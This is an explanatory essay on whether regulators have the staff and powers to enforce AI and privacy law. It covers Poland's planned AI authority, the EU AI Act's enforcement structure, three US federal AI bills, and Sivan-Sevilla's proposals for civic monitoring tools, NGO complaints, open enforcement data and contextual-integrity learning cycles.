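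The Polish government justifies this design by the scarcity of AI specialists. It would be expensive for every sector's regulator to build its own team, and the agencies would compete for the same few people. In the DPA study, former DPA employees told Sivan-Sevilla that an authority with six full-time technical experts can take on complex cases instead of only responding to complaints. As a rough estimate, if each of France's 14 bodies needed six, they would need 84 in total, more than three times as many as the French DPA had. The real number could be much lower, because some of these bodies already have relevant staff. Banks have used machine learning models for decades, as Novelli and colleagues point out, and their supervisors know how to test them.

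Novelli and colleagues compare three designs for national enforcement:

- **A new agency** can recruit for AI from the start but takes a long time to set up and may know little about particular industries.
- **An existing agency** already has an organisation and knows its sector, but may neglect uses of AI outside it.
- **A competence centre inside an existing agency** brings AI experts together with people who know the sector, though it may also have trouble recruiting.

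They use Germany as their example and judge the second and third designs more robust than a new agency, partly because the act's deadlines were so close. The delay weakens that reason, since countries now have until December 2027 to prepare for the first high-risk rules. Poland has tried to deal with the lack of industry knowledge by giving the competition, financial, broadcasting and telecoms regulators seats on KRiBSI.

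KRiBSI's larger problem may be a lack of independence. Earlier drafts of the Polish law gave it its own, legally separate office. After the finance ministry objected to the cost, the February 2026 draft moved the staff who would handle daily enforcement into the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Króliński notes that the ministry would then control the budget and staff of a body meant to oversee the ministry's policy area independently. The draft had not yet reached parliament, which could still change this.

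Poland's government has decided to build a new body even though the country's DPA was among the better-equipped authorities in Sivan-Sevilla's survey. The new body could bring in skills the DPA lacks, but it could also create the competition for experts that the government wants to avoid.

The draft would also let companies ask KRiBSI for a binding opinion on how the act applies to a product, which would help them but add to its work and its need for expertise. An advisory council of 9 to 15 outside experts would provide some of the expertise KRiBSI lacks, although its members would be unpaid and their advice would not be binding.

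### Why the one-stop-shop problem does not carry over directly

Under the GDPR, a slow lead authority can delay a case for people throughout the EU. The AI Act has no equivalent lead authority for most systems. If a recruitment tool breaks the rules in France, the French authority can act against it regardless of where the provider is headquartered. The authority then informs the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must take similar steps.

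This removes much of the reason to set up in a country with a lenient regulator. A weak authority mainly leaves its own residents unprotected, and a strong one elsewhere can partly make up for this. Companies may still have some room to seek leniency, because a provider that needs an outside certificate can choose among approved certifiers in different countries, though most high-risk uses will not need one. Sivan-Sevilla's cybersecurity research showed how hard national governments fought to keep control of certification, but he did not study whether companies look for lenient certifiers.

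AI authorities are also likely to have more freedom to choose their cases than DPAs, most of which have to respond to every complaint. Anyone can complain under the AI Act too, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its market surveillance. A small AI regulator could therefore concentrate on a few dangerous systems.

Enforcement for general-purpose models is centralised, and the Omnibus centralises it further. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), the AI Office now also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model. The AI Office is therefore generally responsible for a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model, while national authorities still supervise a hiring tool that another company builds on that model. National authorities also keep control over some areas, including policing, border management, the courts and financial institutions.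 The AI Office's remit also covers certain systems within large online platforms and search engines, according to Simmons & Simmons' August edition.

The AI Office has far fewer companies to watch than a DPA does. The GDPR covers millions of organisations, from hospitals to small shops, whereas only a handful of developers build the most advanced models. A few dozen good specialists could plausibly follow all of these developers, and they won't have to handle masses of complaints about local shops or employers. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the experience of overstretched DPAs predicts what will happen with frontier AI.

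However, each of these few cases is harder. To test a developer's safety claims, the AI Office needs people who could work for that developer at a much higher salary. Because enforcement is centralised, no national regulator can easily take over if the AI Office falls behind. Centralisation also does not solve the problem of willingness to enforce, which the Irish cases against Meta raised. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also wants to attract AI investment and negotiates trade with the United States, so political pressure could matter as much as a shortage of engineers.

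The Commission's late guidance on the act suggests that it is short of staff too. It missed a February 2026 deadline to publish examples that would help companies tell whether their systems are high-risk, according to Kinstellar's *Europe's AI rulebook is taking shape, but the technology is not waiting* (2026). It published its final guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July 2026, 13 days before those duties took effect. Late guidance can have other causes, such as disagreement over its content, but it leaves companies and national authorities less time to prepare.

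### The objection that the rules are the problem

Some critics think the AI Act's design is a bigger problem than its enforcement. Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* assesses eight recent EU digital laws, including the AI Act, against fourteen criteria for adaptability. It finds that the laws' review clauses and monitoring duties do not reliably lead to changes in the rules. Its main example is the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which lawmakers had to add after drafting had begun because they had not foreseen how important such models would become.

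On this view, giving regulators more staff could make matters worse, because they would enforce outdated rules more thoroughly. One rule at risk of becoming outdated is the threshold for the act's most demanding duties on models, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Novelli and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this figure was quickly becoming outdated because smaller models were growing more capable. But the Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and it can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

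The objection weakens the capacity argument less than it seems to. Someone has to notice that smaller models have become dangerous, gather the evidence and defend a new threshold against companies that may challenge it in court. That takes the same expertise as enforcement. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026), in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, argue for regulatory institutions that constantly observe, learn and adjust, which an agency without specialists could hardly do. The critics are right that money alone won't help if the law gives an agency no good way to act on what it learns.

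### Existing agencies and three federal bills in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law and no general AI regulator. The nine federal laws that Sivan-Sevilla counted for 2022 were narrower. States have filled part of the gap, and more than 28 had passed some form of AI legislation by the end of 2025, according to eTrade for all. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The state's attorney general enforces it alongside many other laws, so the act gives companies new duties without creating a specialised regulator to check compliance.

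At the federal level, the FTC can use its old ban on unfair or deceptive practices against companies that mislead people about AI. In 2026 it also proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF (2026) responded with joint comments. An existing agency can act quickly because Congress does not have to pass a new law. But the agency must then divide its staff between AI cases and its other work, and new leadership can change which cases it brings.

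Members of Congress have made three major proposals that would change this. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place. On paper, each proposal therefore provides both powers and an agency to use them, but the three would need different kinds of capacity.

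Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its regulator would have to decide case by case whether a model is dangerous enough to block, and would need enough expertise to defend that judgment without a fixed standard to cite. A cautious or understaffed agency might rarely try to block a model.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. When a DPA falls behind because it is short of staff, a company can normally carry on while it waits, but under a licensing system a delay would hold up the release. Developers would therefore have a reason to support a larger budget for the regulator, but also to press for quick approvals. An agency with too few evaluators might end up relying on the developers' own tests.

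The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Of the three, it would give the government the most first-hand technical knowledge, although evaluators who work among a company's staff may come to share its outlook or take a job there. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which leaves time to recruit but is a long time in AI development. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. Injured people could sue, so this part of the law would depend less on how many staff the new regulator hires.

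## The remedies he favours: outside scrutiny, open enforcement data and rules that adapt

The Dutch experience suggests that money alone does not make a regulator act, and most of Sivan-Sevilla's proposals concern the pressure on regulators to act. In his 2023 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that outsiders should be able to check regulators, technology companies, and state agencies that use technology on citizens, such as police forces. His work on adaptive regulation adds a way for regulators to revise their own rules.

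### Software for checking implementers from outside

The essay relies mainly on civic technologies, which Sivan-Sevilla wants judges, legislators, oversight committees and ordinary citizens to be able to use. Three of his examples show how these technologies work, though each misses some things because of how it is designed.

| Tool | How it works | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
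| GDPRhub | A public wiki, set up by noyb, that monitors more than 100 web pages for new GDPR decisions | How authorities in different countries decide similar cases | Complaints that never led to a published decision |
| OpenWPM | Visits websites automatically in a modified Firefox browser and records cookies and network traffic | Which companies track visitors, and how | What those companies later do with the data |
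| AppCensus | Examines the code of mobile apps and records what they collect and send as they run | Which personal data leaves the phone, and who receives it | What the recipients later do with the data |

Collections of decisions are more useful for learning how an authority reasons than for measuring how much it does. An authority that closes nearly all its complaints without a decision could look strict on GDPRhub if the few decisions it publishes are harsh. The tools aimed at companies have a longer record in research. By late 2022, researchers had used OpenWPM in 70 peer-reviewed publications and AppCensus to test how well Android developers follow California's privacy law.

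State agencies are harder to check. Some cite trade secrets or non-disclosure agreements and refuse even to confirm that they hold the requested information. Researchers therefore look for traces outside the agency. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed how governments had used the Pegasus spyware to hack the phones of journalists, activists and opposition parties. Sivan-Sevilla also scanned American county systems from outside. But an algorithm that scores benefit claims on a government computer leaves few outside traces except its decisions.

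He has used these methods on companies himself. In 2020, he and three colleagues published *Unaccounted Privacy Violation*, a study of how trackers follow people between news, health and education websites. They ran six browsing experiments and looked for persistent identifiers, codes that let a tracker recognise the same user across visits. About a third of the outside companies they observed persistently identified users across these types of site. Trackers on health sites were the most likely to do this, although earlier research had rated those sites as less risky. The study shows that a tracker could connect someone's visit to a health site with the news they read, but not whether it used that connection or whether a court would find it illegal.

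Companies can also change their technique. In 2025, Sivan-Sevilla, Patrick Parham and Lee McGuigan published *"Cookie-less" identification for/against privacy?*, on ways of recognising people without the cookies that browsers increasingly block. Some of these methods turn a person's login email address into an identifier that companies can match directly between their servers. A tool that only counted cookies would then detect less tracking even if companies recognised just as many people. Researchers therefore have to keep updating their tools, which is one reason the essay calls for coordinated and well-funded efforts.

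Sivan-Sevilla concedes that the most alarming practices arguably happen on companies' servers and that tools on the user's side offer "a very limited view". This limit matters even more for AI models. An outsider can ask a chatbot thousands of questions to look for bias or dangerous advice, but the developer keeps the training data, unreleased versions and internal safety tests private. Checking those requires a legal right of access, such as the AI Office now has. In the essay, he therefore calls for new transparency duties as well as better tools.

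### Enforcement by NGOs

Someone also has to use the measurements to bring a case. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf. In *The civic transformation of data privacy implementation in Europe* (2023), Sivan-Sevilla, Mizrahi-Borohovich and Newman studied how thirteen European NGOs took part in enforcing the law. They analysed the groups' GDPR complaints and the news articles published on the groups' websites from 2018 to 2022.

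They classified the NGOs' work by scope, national or transnational, and by goal, direct or strategic. Direct work included helping individual citizens, while strategic work included changing how regulators apply the law to millions of people. The thirteen NGOs converged on transnational, strategic work. Sivan-Sevilla explains in an interview with Robinson (2023), in *Europe's Data Privacy Revolution*, that the NGOs had begun with different priorities. Consumer organisations wanted better privacy for their members, older groups such as Privacy International had mostly monitored governments, and noyb emerged with the GDPR to push for consistent enforcement across Europe.

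Some very large fines followed complaints by NGOs. In January 2019, the French authority fined Google €50 million after two NGOs complained. Luxembourg's authority fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 after a collective complaint by the French group La Quadrature du Net, and the Greek authority fined Clearview AI €20 million in 2022 after a complaint by Homo Digitalis.

Sivan-Sevilla tells Robinson that without NGOs, such breaches "would never turn into giant fines". The study can't support a claim that strong, because it covers only NGOs that chose to take part and doesn't compare them with similar cases without NGOs. Regulators have also imposed very large fines after investigations they opened themselves. The study's reliance on the NGOs' own news pages may add some bias, since a group is more likely to publicise a campaign against Google than its help for one customer of a local bank.

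His explanation of why NGOs matter is more convincing. NGOs bring legal and technical expertise that most complainants lack, and they can choose their cases more freely than most DPAs. They also have no national industry to protect. He suggests that the Irish authority might face a conflict of interest because the companies it regulates contribute so much to Ireland's tax revenue.

But NGOs do not address a large part of the enforcement gap. Mizrahi-Borohovich, Newman and Sivan-Sevilla find that civic engagement reduced the differences between countries in cross-border cases but left national regulators considerable discretion in domestic ones. NGOs give little attention to local problems, such as a bank's misuse of customer data, so someone with a purely local complaint in Romania or the Czech Republic still depends on an understaffed authority. NGOs help most where a regulator is reluctant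 or lacks expertise, and least where it has too many complaints.

They also need legal standing, the right to bring a case, which varies by country. The GDPR lets each member state decide whether an NGO may act without authorisation from an affected person. A case can fail even with a named complainant. In June 2025, the Belgian authority dismissed 16 complaints noyb had lodged against prominent companies, according to Clifford Chance's *Belgian DPA decision on NOYB cookie complaints* (2025). The firm says the decisions sparked considerable debate about advocacy groups' role in starting enforcement.

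Going to court is harder still. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Mapping data protection legal mobilization before the CJEU*, examined all the data protection judgments of the EU's Court of Justice from 2014 to 2023. An NGO cannot take a member state to that court for breaking EU law, and strict rules limit direct challenges to EU measures, so it usually has to persuade a national judge to refer a question. This takes money, contacts and knowledge of EU law, which gives well-equipped groups more influence over which issues reach the court. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou judge the litigation a success overall but "elitist" in its objectives, problems and actors.

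AI will put more strain on these groups. In its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), noyb describes 11 complaints against Meta's plan to train AI on Europeans' personal data, along with action against X, and predicts that AI issues will take up significant resources. Browser tools could not have measured this use, because much of the data was already on the companies' servers.

### Opening up enforcement records

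Sivan-Sevilla wants regulators to publish what they do because he found it hard to get the information from them. Collecting answers for his DPA study took more than a year of constant reminders. According to the essay, 58% of national authorities responded, but that figure includes Hamburg's regional authority. Without it, the rate is 55%.

He concludes that regulators "resist scrutiny rather than invite it". The low response rate is weak evidence of resistance because, by his own argument, an understaffed authority may not have time for a researcher's questionnaire. Either way, voluntary surveys are a poor basis for holding regulators to account.

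His alternative is for agencies to publish enforcement data in a consistent, machine-readable format, so that software can collect and compare it over time. Sivan-Sevilla, Nissenbaum and Parham (2022) suggested this in *Public Comment for FTC's Commercial Surveillance ANPR*, after the FTC asked the public in its *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* notice whether it should write new privacy rules. They also argue that asking consumers to consent to privacy policies is ineffective and may be an "unfair and deceptive" practice. They discuss using third parties in enforcement and ways to make companies more forthcoming about their data practices.

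A useful record might give the date of each complaint, whether the authority investigated, what it decided and how large any fine was. With such records, Sivan-Sevilla could have separated investigations prompted by complaints from those an authority opened itself, which he could not do with his ratios. Researchers could also check whether a larger budget led to more investigations or only to faster replies.

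Even in a common format, enforcement data might not be comparable, because authorities may define a "case" or an "investigation" differently. Rankings could also reward the wrong work. A simple count of fines, for example, would put Slovakia first because it issued many small ones. Readers could interpret such figures more easily if authorities published reasons for their decisions, especially decisions not to investigate.

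For state agencies, the essay proposes a public register of the technologies that government uses and their purposes. It cites ai.gov, where American federal agencies had begun to list their uses of AI. Journalists and lawyers could use such a register to work out what to ask about. But agencies would fill it in themselves, and a police force that hides its spyware has a strong reason to leave it out. Someone independent would need the power to check the entries.

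None of these measures gives an agency more staff. Published backlogs could strengthen its case for a larger budget, but the government can still refuse. Outside scrutiny may add to an agency's workload, because software that detects violations automatically can help NGOs file complaints faster than a small authority can answer them.

### Contextual integrity and three learning cycles

Sivan-Sevilla thinks consent notices do not protect people, so better enforcement of the rules behind them would do little good. He prefers the standard of contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is the appropriate flow of information. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum describes the norms for a flow using five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the principle under which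 it passes. If a doctor tells an advertiser about symptoms that a patient described in confidence, the recipient and the principle change, and the flow breaks the norm.

In *Regulatory CI*, Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla turn the theory into a method for regulators. They describe a setting by its purposes, the roles people play, what people in each role want, the types of information involved and the norms. They then draw a network of who learns what and who decides what, and use game theory to predict how the parties will act.

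Their example is Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that obtained data on 87 million Facebook users without consent and used it mainly for political advertising. The analysis runs as follows:

1. A regulator and other stakeholders agree that the setting is an election. Its purpose is to choose representatives legitimately, so voters must be free from manipulation.
2. They model two decisions: how a person uses social media and which advertisement a campaign shows. If the campaign cannot see the person's activity, neither decision depends on the other.
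3. They add the hidden flow. Personality influences both what people do on social media and how they react to advertising, so a campaign that sees the activity can infer the personality and choose its advertisement accordingly. The best choice for each side now depends on what the other does, but the user does not know this and cannot take it into account.
4. The regulator prohibits the flow and monitors the market. Without it, an advertiser's revenue from a group of people should be independent of how much they use social media. If some advertisers earn much more from heavy users, the regulator investigates.

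The last step can only raise a suspicion, because heavy users may, for example, be younger and respond differently to advertising for that reason. Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla call their own diagrams "simple and unrealistic".

They want regulators to keep revising such models through three parallel learning cycles:

| Cycle | Question for the regulator | Suggested methods |
|---|---|---|
| New risks | Do the norms serve the purpose of the setting? | A register of companies that process data, "privacy hackathons", public comments on the models |
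| Monitoring | Do companies follow the norms? | Measurements of trackers, comparisons of privacy policies, access to company records |
| Review of the rules | Do tools such as consent notices work? | User surveys, protected whistleblowers |

The proposal assumes an agency with strong legal powers. European DPAs have them, but Congress would need to expand the FTC's. It also assumes the agency has people who can build and update these models. Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that regulators often lack the expertise and resources to understand information flows. They suggest funding fellowships for academics to work with regulators, which is the closest their proposal comes to supplying capacity. An authority with one technical expert, as Romania's had, would still struggle to run all three cycles. Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla describe their model as an ideal type and leave its feasibility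 to future work.

Prégent (2025) challenges the underlying theory in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, arguing that contextual integrity cannot assess technologies that severely disrupt established social practices. A chatbot that people use as a search engine, doctor and confidant might be such a case, since it is unclear which setting's norms should apply. The first learning cycle partly answers this objection, because stakeholders can work out new norms from a setting's purpose, but they would still have to agree on what the setting is.

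Sivan-Sevilla is still working on adaptive regulation. The 2026 talk in CNIL's programme was on *What is Lacking in Adaptive Regulation?*, in which he, Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux, Konrad Kollnig and Christian Fieseler systematically map gaps in the research.

### Coordinating committees and faster rulemaking

Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach have called for government coordination committees to design policies for fast-moving technologies. Sivan-Sevilla objects in the essay that there is little discussion of how to hold anyone accountable once a policy is in force. Such a committee could also help with enforcement by setting the common format for enforcement data and sharing scarce specialists between agencies, though it would need those agencies to cooperate.

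Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism*, focus on how slowly American agencies make rules. They cite an average of about four years, from a government study of 16 rules that took from one year to nearly 14. They want Congress to let agencies write and revise rules more quickly, require continuous adversarial testing of some systems, and license or certify some products before sale. They also propose "policy sandboxes", in which a regulator tries out closer oversight and adjusts its requirements as it learns.

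These proposals would give regulators powers that outside scrutiny cannot. They also address a problem that Cohen and colleagues describe, in which well-resourced companies use public comments to delay rules and prepare lawsuits. The learning cycles could make this problem worse, because a regulator would keep reopening its models and rules for comment. Faster procedures would reduce the delay, but an agency would still need experts to judge the companies' submissions.

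Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave out law enforcement and border control, where they say different due process considerations apply. Their reforms would therefore not cover police use of facial recognition or spyware, which are among Sivan-Sevilla's main examples of technology that escapes public scrutiny.
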